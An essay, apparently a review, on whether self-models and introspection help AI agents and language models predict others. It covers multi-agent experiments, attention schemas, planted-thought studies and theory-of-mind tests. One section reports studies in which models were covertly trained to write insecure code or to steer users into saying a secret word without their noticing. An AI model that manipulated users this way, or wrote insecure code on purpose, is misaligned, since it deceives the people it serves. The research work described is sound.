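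An agent can practise guessing goals on itself because it can check those guesses against its actual goal, which it can't do when it guesses another agent's. On a set of team combat tasks, MetaMind had a 54% higher win rate than earlier agents that also learned without central control. It adapted to new groups 2.4 times as well as centrally trained agents. These figures compare whole systems that differ in many ways, so they don't show how much of the gain comes from practising on oneself.

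*Artificial Empathy* (Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan, 2026) uses a self-model for an earlier step, detecting that another agent is present. The system starts with the network of an agent that had learned to collect food in a small grid. It is then shown a grid in which one dot moves purposefully to the lower-left edge and another wanders at random, without labels for which dot is an agent or what actions either takes. It is trained to predict each new scene as the result of a choice by something like itself, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original network. The random dot's movements don't fit this explanation well.

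After 35 episodes, the system could imitate the purposeful dot almost as well as the original. But Kuhn and colleagues compared it only with the original and a random walk, not with a system that started from scratch. The result therefore shows that self-based prediction can work here, but not that it works better than starting from scratch. They also chose a starting agent built much like the one it had to recognise, and say they haven't tested how quickly the method fails as the two become less alike.

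### A network that makes itself easier to predict

The self-models described so far help an agent predict others without changing the agent itself. But learning to predict yourself can also change you. For example, a person who must say in advance where she will be every afternoon may start keeping regular habits.

Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, looked for this effect in networks that recognised handwritten digits, sorted small photographs or judged whether film reviews were favourable. Each network also had to predict some of its own activations, the values that its internal units take as it works. Training reduced a combined error:

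total error = *w*₁ × (error on the task) + *w*₂ × (average squared error in predicting itself)

The network can reduce the second part by making better predictions or by becoming easier to predict. Suppose the value of one unit alternates between −10 and 10, and the network always guesses 0. The squared error is 100. If the value alternates between −5 and 5 instead, the error falls to 25, even though the network still guesses 0.

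The networks did become simpler. The connections in their final layer varied less in strength than those in ordinary networks, and the estimated number of parameters they effectively used was lower. By that estimate, the networks generally became simpler as self-prediction counted for more in training. Accuracy mostly stayed the same or fell slightly, though it rose a little for film reviews. When self-prediction counted very heavily, the smallest networks trained on digits failed to learn the task properly.

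The self-modelling in these networks is minimal. In the digit networks, the layer that predicted the activations also received them as input, so its task was closer to copying than to introspection. Premakumar and colleagues suggest that simpler agents should also be easier for others to predict, and so make better partners. They didn't test this, but two of them worked on a study that did.

Robots have a less social reason to model themselves, which is that they can try out movements on the model instead of testing them all in reality. In *On the Origins of Self-Modeling*, Kwiatkowski, Hu and colleagues (2022) found that a robot's model of its own movements became more useful in proportion to the robot's complexity. This supports the idea that self-models first helped animals to control complicated bodies, as in the clambering hypothesis.

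### Attention schemas in machines

Transformers, the artificial neural networks behind today's chatbots, have a kind of attention that lets some parts of the input influence the result more than others. *Attention Schema-based Attention Control (ASAC)* (2025) gives transformers an attention schema to help them manage this attention. Graziano proposed that the brain has such a schema, a simplified model of its own attention.

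Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024), in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether a schema also helps a network interpret other agents. They trained networks to classify pictures of things such as golf balls and garbage trucks, and trained some of them to predict their own attention as well. They then recorded the attention of one network, the sender, and made a scrambled copy of each record. A second network, the receiver, had to learn to tell the real records from the scrambled ones, a task in which guessing would be right half the time.

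| | Receiver has a schema | Receiver has none |
|---|---|---|
| Sender has a schema | 81% | 71% |
| Sender has none | 55% | 53% |

A schema in the receiver helped by 10 percentage points when the sender also had one, but by only about 2 points when it didn't. A schema in the sender helped much more, by 18 to 26 points. Modelling its own attention made a network somewhat better at reading others, and far easier for others to read. It didn't make networks better at classifying pictures or at switching to a new set of pictures, so the schema didn't simply add general ability.

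The sender's advantage may come from switching off attention rather than from modelling it. Networks with a schema also had a component that switched off part of their attention, and the researchers recorded the attention after this step. A pattern full of zeros might be easier to distinguish from its scrambled version even if the network had never learned to predict it. To rule this out, the researchers would need senders that switch off attention in the same way but don't model it.

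Pairs of networks then had to cooperate by taking turns colouring parts of the same picture, without access to each other's choice for that turn. Both earned points for newly coloured pixels and lost points when they chose the same ones. Pairs in which both networks had a schema scored 2.04 on average, mixed pairs 1.91 and pairs without schemas 1.76.

In the mixed pairs, the network without a schema coloured more and more pixels as training went on, while the one with a schema coloured few. Farrell and colleagues infer that only the network without a schema had learned to predict its partner.

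### Being readable helps your partner

That result is awkward for an argument about competition. The two painting networks shared their reward, so it didn't matter which of them did the predicting. If each had earned points only for its own pixels, and both had behaved in the same way, the network without a schema would have done better, because it would have gained from its partner's self-model without needing one.

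In hide-and-seek, being predictable is a disadvantage. If a seeker's guesses improve from 50% to 70% correct, the hider escapes 30% of the time instead of 50%. A monkey whose fear becomes easier to see will lose more fruit, unless its self-model improves its own predictions enough to compensate. Selection could favour predictable animals if they mostly deal with partners who share the gains, as in Premakumar and colleagues' example of lions hunting together.

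A robot that works with people may gain from modelling itself mainly by becoming easier to understand. Chella, Pipitone and colleagues (2020), in *Developing Self-Awareness in Robots via Inner Speech*, designed a robot that talks to itself, sometimes aloud, so that people can follow its reasoning and judge how far to trust it. They also expect self-awareness to help robots adapt to unforeseen changes and understand other minds, but the paper presents a design and doesn't test these benefits.

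### Identical agents that grow apart

Copies are easy to predict only while they remain copies. Liu (2026), in *Self-Emergence Agent Architecture*, describes agents that start out identical and become different by living together. Each agent has a few internal states, such as calm, alert, impulsive and pessimistic, and a table of the odds of moving from one to another. The agents go round this loop:

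1. Each observes the others and acts according to its current state.
2. It reflects on the outcome, asking whether the action fitted its habits and whether those habits should change.
3. A language model turns the reflection into a small change to the table of odds.
4. The agent rewrites a short description of who it is.

Suppose an agent is equally likely to move into each of the four states, and a reflection adds 0.05 to the probability of becoming calm. After rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1, the chance of calm is 28.6% and the others are 23.8% each. The agent will be calm slightly more often, which affects what happens to it and what it reflects on next, so small differences can grow.

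In simulations without a language model, the agents developed distinct and stable personalities, while control agents did not. With a language model, these differences showed up in how the agents described themselves. When five of them deliberated, one became a centre of agreement and another was unanimously rejected by the others.

The control agents also reflected, but they couldn't use their reflections to change their tables of odds, so unsurprisingly they stayed alike. The comparison shows that identical agents can become individuals by editing their own habits, but it doesn't isolate the effect of comparing oneself with others, which is meant to create the boundary between self and other.

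If agents become less alike in this way, each one's knowledge of itself becomes a worse guide to the others. An agent that knows how it differs from the others could judge when to stop assuming they are like it, but this requires knowing about them as well as itself.

### Does a self-aware machine need company?

Solé and Seoane (2022), in *Evolution of Brains and Computers*, suggest that self-consciousness is a side effect of mindreading. They think that if self-awareness requires evolution and social interaction, building a conscious AI might require agents that communicate with each other.

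This conclusion depends on the others-first account, which remains unproven even for animals. Even if animals needed company to become self-aware, a designer could build a self-aware machine without recreating the social conditions in which animals evolved. Premakumar and colleagues' networks learned to predict their own activations without other agents. Solé and Seoane's claim is more plausible for a concept of oneself as one individual among others, since a machine that had never encountered another agent would have little reason to form that concept.

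Bennett, Welsh and Ciaunica (2024) argue in *Why Is Anything Conscious?* that an organism that acts on the world has to tell the changes it causes from those that others cause. They call whatever makes this distinction a "causal identity". An organism with a causal identity for itself has a first-order self, even if no one else is around to be aware of it. A second-order self does require others, because it is the organism's prediction of how another will predict it. The spearman in Dix's story has one when he realises that he looks aggressive.

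They also argue that having a first-order self implies having experiences. Their argument applies to living bodies shaped by natural selection, which are attracted to some conditions and repelled by others. MARTI-5, the program that found its own racket in Pong, also distinguishes changes it causes from other changes, but it has no body to keep alive. So even if they are right about animals, it doesn't follow that such a program feels anything.

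### Could a machine do without awareness?

In *On the evolutionary cognitive pressure for experiential awareness*, Sritriratanarak and Garcia (2025) argue that animals need experiential awareness only because of their evolutionary history. They define it as the ability to identify a here and now, to separate it from the past, and to include oneself in it. Early animals evolved automatic reactions, such as fleeing from danger. Mammals later evolved the ability to imagine possible futures, using the same brain circuits that process what they see. A monkey that imagined a leopard might therefore run from it, unless something in its brain registered that the leopard wasn't there.

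A chess program can evaluate positions in which it loses its queen without triggering a reaction like panic. Designers don't have to build automatic reactions into the parts of a machine that simulate possible events, so Sritriratanarak and Garcia conclude that machines could be arbitrarily intelligent without experiential awareness.

Their argument works for the problem of the imaginary leopard, but a robot acting in the world still has to know which of the situations in its memory is the current one. Otherwise it may step off a ledge that it has only imagined to be safe. In Sritriratanarak and Garcia's own formal model, each imagined future also includes a representation of the planner. A machine may not need an animal's way of keeping track of the present, but it is less clear that it can plan well without any model of itself.

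Their definition does not mention feeling either, and they take no position on whether the awareness they describe is felt. Theories of consciousness disagree about how much a self-model matters. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) explains that, on Graziano's theory, an AI system with attention and a descriptive model of that attention might become conscious. If asked what it was, it might reply that it felt like a mind focusing on the questioner's words, and this would accurately report what its model contained. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) likewise treats self-modelling as strong evidence of consciousness if Graziano's theory is right, but it also considers theories that emphasise other features. Farrell and colleagues' painting networks would earn the same rewards whichever theory was true.

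## Do language models know themselves, and does it help them predict others?

The painting networks had to learn about their partners from scratch, but a language model, the kind of network behind today's chatbots, learns about people before it has a character of its own. Developers first train it to predict the next word in text by many authors, much of it about what people want, fear and believe. They then train it to answer as one character, such as a helpful assistant.

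Unlike Humphrey's introspectionist, a language model has no experience of hunger to draw on, but it has learned from thousands of descriptions of people who have gone hungry. Its knowledge of others doesn't start from its own case, so it is closer to the others-first account than to Humphrey's, though we can learn little about how animals evolved from how a machine is trained.

This also limits how much self-knowledge could help a language model predict people. In the berry calculation, your own choice added only about a tenth of a percentage point once you had seen 20 other people choose, and a language model has learned from far more people than that. Knowing itself might still help it predict copies of itself or similar models, because people wrote most of its training text before it existed.

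### Describing habits that nobody mentioned

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models to behave in certain ways without ever describing the behaviour to them. The models could often describe it anyway. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, reproduced the effect with three kinds of habit:

- Some models learned to prefer a 50% chance of a large reward to a smaller but certain one.
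- Others learned to write insecure computer code.
- Others learned to steer a conversation so that the other person would say a secret word, either "ring" or "spring", without realising what was going on.

The researchers then asked the models about themselves. For example, they asked the gambling models whether they preferred risk or safety, and the word-game models which word they were trying to get the user to say.

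Bozoukov and colleagues wanted to know how little they could change a model and still get this result. Each layer of a network contains large grids of numbers. Retraining a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 means adjusting a million numbers. They instead added a grid made by multiplying one column of numbers by one row, which for a grid of that size means adjusting only 2,000, and they did this in a single layer. These are the shares of answers that they classed as self-aware:

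| Trained habit | Smallest change, one layer | Larger change, all layers |
|---|---|---|
| Risky gambles | 100% | 100% |
| Insecure code | 85% | 82% |
| Secret word "ring" | 66% | 72% |
| Secret word "spring" | 56% | 68% |

Bozoukov and colleagues could get similar results without the new grid by adding one fixed pattern to the model's activations. The patterns for gambling and for insecure code had almost nothing in common, and using one in place of the other produced self-aware answers only 10–22% of the time. They suggest that the models may adopt separate personas for separate situations, without any unified awareness of themselves.

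An even simpler explanation may be that a pattern pushes everything a model writes towards risk, so that it chooses risky gambles and also answers "risk" when asked what it prefers. The answer would be true, and the model wouldn't have learned it from anyone's description, but it could give that answer without examining its own habits.

### Predicting your own answers

A more demanding test is whether a model knows something about itself that an outside observer can't learn. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls the idea that it does the "privileged access hypothesis". Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested it like this:

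1. They collected a model's answers to thousands of short prompts, such as an unfinished sentence.
2. They trained the model to answer questions about those answers without giving them first. If it would complete "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji", the second letter of its answer would be "u".
3. They trained a second model on the same facts about the first.
4. Both models then predicted how the first would respond to new kinds of prompts.

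If the first model had nothing to go on but its training examples, the second should have done equally well. It didn't:

| Model to predict | Correct when predicting itself | Correct when the other predicts it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour less accurately than Llama predicted its own, even though GPT-4o was the more capable model. More training didn't close the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy levelled off at about 35%. In another experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from a different model. Its predictions about itself changed too, matching its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%, although they hadn't trained it to predict the new behaviour.

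Binder and colleagues suspect that the model works out what it would answer and then reads off the second letter. This would be simulation in the philosophers' sense. It would explain why models failed to predict the main character of a story they would write, since they can't run through a whole story before giving a one-word answer. It would also mean that models don't need to look inward, just as Gordon argued that people don't.

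The advantage disappeared for at least one habit, changing an answer when a user asks "Are you sure?" Llama correctly predicted whether it would do this 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, trained on the same facts about Llama, was right 76.5% of the time.

Later studies disagree about whether models have privileged access. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) used the same kind of comparison with two small models and found that each predicted the other as well as it predicted itself. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own answers helped another model predict what it would do, and helped more than explanations by other models, even stronger ones.

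Two other studies found no privileged access. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) tested whether models could tell if their "temperature", the setting that controls how randomly they choose words, was high or low. They did no better than chance, and no better than when judging other models. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Song and colleagues found that models' judgements about grammar matched their own probabilities for sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

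Some of this disagreement may come from differences between the tasks. A model can predict a one-word answer by producing it internally, but it has no similar way to find out its sampling temperature. Training also matters, since Binder and colleagues' models predicted their own behaviour poorly until they were trained on 30,000 examples.

### Noticing a planted thought

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models notice changes to their own activations. Lindsey works at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and so could alter them from inside:

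1. He recorded a model's activations when it was asked about a word such as "bread", and subtracted its average activations for other words. The remainder was a pattern for bread.
2. He told the model that researchers could plant thoughts in it, and asked whether it detected one.
3. On some trials he added the pattern to the model's activations while it answered.
4. He counted a success only if the model reported a planted thought before mentioning the word, and then named it correctly.

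Claude Opus 4.1, the joint best performer, succeeded on about 20% of trials when the pattern had the right strength and went into the right layer. It never reported a planted thought in 100 trials without one, and the patterns didn't make it more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions. In one failed trial, Lindsey planted "ocean", and the model denied noticing anything and added that the ocean was calm. When he asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual without explaining that he might plant thoughts, only two of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the word.

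Models trained only to predict text showed no overall ability to detect planted thoughts, and they often claimed to detect one when there was none. Claude's ability to detect them seems to depend at least partly on the later training that gives it a character.

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word such as "bread" into the model's side of the conversation. When he asked about it, the model usually said the word was an accident. If he also added the pattern for bread to the model's earlier activations, it was more likely to accept the word as its own. The model seems to compare the word with what it had been about to say, a little like an animal using an efference copy.

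### Can a model tell what it has noticed?

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated Lindsey's main experiment with 821 words and two large models that anyone can download, Qwen and Llama. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported a planted thought on 4–54% of trials but named the right word on only 1–14%. About three-quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple", regardless of the planted word. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual without knowing what it is.

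Qwen also made a mistake that looks like projection. At many layers, when it had a planted thought and was asked whether *another* model had one, it answered yes as often as it did about itself. Lederman and Mahowald interpret this as a general tendency to answer yes to such questions, so they relied on layers where Qwen claimed planted thoughts for itself much more often than for others. Even at those layers, at one setting, it said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands.

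Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that models specifically detect changes to their activations. In Lindsey's experiment, every trial was either normal or had a planted thought, so a model could succeed just by noticing something odd. Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt pushed the model towards a word but nobody altered its activations directly. Four downloadable models often mistook these for trials with planted thoughts, even after the researchers had explained the difference. The researchers couldn't run the test on the Claude models that Lindsey used.

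They also argue that a correct report wouldn't be enough. A program could print "my activations were altered" whenever some number inside it passed a threshold, without representing that number as a state of its own. Carruthers and Williams made a similar point about monkeys that look into tubes.

*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) offers the strongest reply so far. The researchers gave a smaller Qwen model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. Its sensitivity to planted concepts rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Its responses also carried more information about which of nine concepts had been planted, up from 0.61 bits to 1.05. The maximum is log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits, so the model had some information about the concept but too little to identify it reliably. Lederman and Mahowald object that planting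 a concept makes a model more likely to mention it anyway, so the extra information needn't come from recognising the planted concept.

The evolutionary argument depends on an animal recognizing which internal state it is in. A monkey that notices only that something inside it is unusual can't tell hunger from fear, so it learns nothing about whether a hungry rival will fight.

### How well do models understand others?

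Researchers have mostly tested language models' theory of mind with stories about false beliefs. By 2024 GPT-4 could solve 75% of the tasks in one such set. But the psychologist Tomer Ullman had shown in 2023 that small changes to the stories made models fail. In one change, the object was in a transparent bag, so the character could see it and had no reason to be wrong about it. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), later researchers fixed many of these errors by spelling out what the change implied. Some of the failures may therefore have come more from missing physical facts, such as that people can see into a transparent bag, than from poor reasoning about beliefs.

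Critics also question what passing these tests shows. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) says a valid test must require the model to separate what someone else believes from what the model itself knows, and must not be solvable by simpler processes such as matching keywords. The second requirement reflects the behaviour-reading objection, which is especially hard to answer for a model that may have seen the test, or many stories like it, in its training data.

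Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, tested models with a game in which they had to act on what players knew. The model and a teammate play against two opponents. The model reads a description of people entering and leaving a room and moving objects between containers. It then learns which player will have to name the contents of one container. A right answer earns a point. The model can give up half a point to tell another player what is in a container or to ask another player about it, or it can pass without losing anything.

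The model should tell its teammate something only if the teammate doesn't already know it. When the model itself has to answer, and it left the room while others were still inside, it should ask its teammate, because the others may have moved things.

Ackerman tested 28 models released since May 2024, and ten people as a comparison. When models had to choose an action immediately, those older than GPT-5 did no better than chance at any of the tasks. Several newer ones matched people at tracking what others knew, but none did much better than chance at recognising their own ignorance. These are averages for a group of the more successful models, where guessing would score 50%:

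| What the model has to recognise | Normal description | With a list of who knows what |
|---|---|---|
| Whether it knows the answer itself | 53% | 92% |
| Whether its teammate knows the answer | 89% | 98% |
| Whether its teammate's belief is true | 64% | 97% |
| Whether a player is a teammate or an opponent | 61% | 77% |

The last column shows that the models could generally choose the right action once they had the relevant facts. Their performance on the teammate tasks fell when they had to track more changes in what players knew, but not when the description just contained more events. This suggests they were following what players knew and not just matching the story to familiar ones.

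Models did much better when they could reason in writing before acting. The best were then nearly perfect at all the tasks, including recognising their own ignorance. Models succeeded at that task more often when they referred to themselves as "I" in their reasoning than when they used "you", as the description did. Treating oneself as a player who can miss things like anyone else may help, but "I" may instead be more common in reasoning that is already going well.

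### Is the gap really about the self?

The scoring is one of two other possible explanations for why the models did poorly at recognizing their own ignorance. Asking loses half a point and a correct answer earns one, so asking raises the expected score only if the model thinks there is more than a 50% chance that its information is out of date. At 30%, asking gains 0.3 points on average but loses 0.5. The apes deciding whether to look into a tube faced the same kind of calculation. But Ackerman also asked models directly about what they and others knew. They were right 95% of the time about their teammate and only 61.5% of the time about themselves, so the penalty for asking can't be the whole explanation.

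The other is that the description includes events the teammate missed but leaves out events the model missed, so the model has to infer that it may have missed something. Allowing for an event that isn't mentioned could be harder whether the model or the teammate missed it. A fairer comparison would include rounds in which the teammate, too, might have missed something that the description doesn't mention.

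Even so, the newer models can track what others know while failing to recognise gaps in their own knowledge. Across the models that acted immediately, success at recognising their own ignorance was unrelated to success at the other tasks. If a model understood others by first consulting its own knowledge, the two should be correlated.

Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*, found that three small models could become much more willing to claim consciousness or a soul without any significant change in their theory-of-mind scores. A model can make such claims without knowing anything about itself, so the result doesn't show that self-knowledge is useless for understanding others.

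### Do models expect others to be like them?

*People will agree what I think* (2024) examines whether language models, like the people in the sandwich-board study, overestimate how many others would agree with their choices. Such a result would be hard to interpret because models learn from text by people who make the same mistake. A model might reproduce the mistake without using its own choice at all.

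Bozoukov and colleagues' models offer a way around this, because the researchers trained them to prefer gambles. If a trained model predicted more gambling by other players than a copy without that training did, the training would have to be the cause. However, the researchers asked the models only about themselves, so they did not test this.

According to Lindsey, Song and colleagues found that language models predicted similar models better than dissimilar ones, but had no additional advantage in predicting themselves. We would expect this from projection without introspection. Models that have learned from similar text in similar ways will tend to make similar judgements, so each can use its own judgement to predict the others'.

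Binder and colleagues came closest to testing whether better self-knowledge helps a model deal with copies of itself. They trained GPT-4o to predict its own answers, then gave it a task in which copies must settle on the same choice without communicating. Its score rose from −0.05 before training to 0 after, which they still count as low. But the task was very different from those it had trained on, such as predicting the second letter of a word, and the model was no better at most other tests of self-knowledge. The training may have taught it too narrow a skill to be useful elsewhere.

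### Two-thirds of the average

Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, tested whether models reason differently about opponents like themselves, using a game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100 and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If the others pick at random, their average will be about 50, so the best pick is 33. If they all work that out and pick 33, the best pick is 22, and if they all pick 22, it is 15. Repeating this reasoning leads to 0, the Nash equilibrium. People usually pick a number between 22 and 33.

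Kim gave 28 models the game 50 times in each of three versions, 4,200 trials in all. The opponents were humans, other AI models or "AI models like you". These are the typical (median) guesses of some of the models:

| Model | Against humans | Against other AIs | Against AIs "like you" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 20 | 15 | 10 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 15 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19 | 8.25 | 3.25 |
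| GPT-5 | 21.8 | 0 | 0 |

Twenty-three of the models guessed significantly lower against other AIs than against humans. Kim classes 21 of them as self-aware and excludes the other two, which guessed higher against AIs "like you" than against other AIs. Kim concludes that the 21 consider themselves the most rational players, followed by other AIs and then humans.

Most of the difference doesn't require self-knowledge, because a model only needs to believe that AIs reason further than people do, and it could have learned that from text. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) reports that people, too, expect language models to be rational, and their expectation is not self-awareness.

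Adding the words "like you" is the real test, and it lowered the 21 models' typical guesses by only 1.15 points on average. Twelve of them already typically guessed 0 against other AIs, so they couldn't go any lower. Kim acknowledges this limit and that the results may depend on the wording of the prompt.

A lower guess isn't clear evidence of self-knowledge in any case. If all the players are exact copies that always pick the same number, they tie, whether that number is 0 or 60. If the copies vary a little, as these models did, a player does better by guessing lower than the rest. GPT-4o's average guess against AIs like itself was 11.6, so the winning number in a large group of GPT-4os would be about 7.7. Its typical guess was 11, so a copy that could predict the others would have done better by guessing lower.

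A better test would use a game with no obvious rational answer, such as choosing between red and black berries. A model could then succeed with its copies only by knowing which color it tends to pick.

### Testing whether self-knowledge helps

None of these studies shows that self-knowledge makes a language model better at predicting others. To find out, researchers would have to improve some models' self-knowledge and leave everything else as similar as possible. They could do this by combining methods that already exist:

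1. Take many copies of a model and give them all an unusual habit, such as a taste for risky gambles, without describing it.
2. Train half of them to predict their own choices, and the other half to predict the choices of an unrelated model, with the same number and kind of questions.
3. Check that the first half now know themselves better than the second half do, and better than an outside observer with the same examples.
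4. Have all of them predict three kinds of player in situations that none of them has met: untrained copies with the same habit, copies with the opposite habit, and people.

Suppose every model starts out at 55% correct. If both halves rise to 65% for all three kinds of player, they have only become better at answering questions about hypothetical choices. If only the self-trained half improves, and only with copies that share its habit, self-knowledge helps through projection: the models assume that others will choose as they would. Humphrey's argument requires more than projection, because a well-fed monkey has to predict a hungry one. If it applies to these models, the self-trained half should also get better at predicting cautious copies after learning that they have the opposite habit, because it knows its own habit and can correct for the difference.

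Researchers could also adapt the blindfold test by switching on the pattern for risk-taking whenever a blue label appears, and doing nothing when a green one does, while the model reads neutral text and makes no choices. They would then switch the pattern off and have the model predict the behaviour of two strangers, one with each label. Nobody would have explained the labels, and the model would have no record of its own behaviour. If it predicted that only the stranger with the blue label would gamble, it would have used a state of its own to predict someone else.
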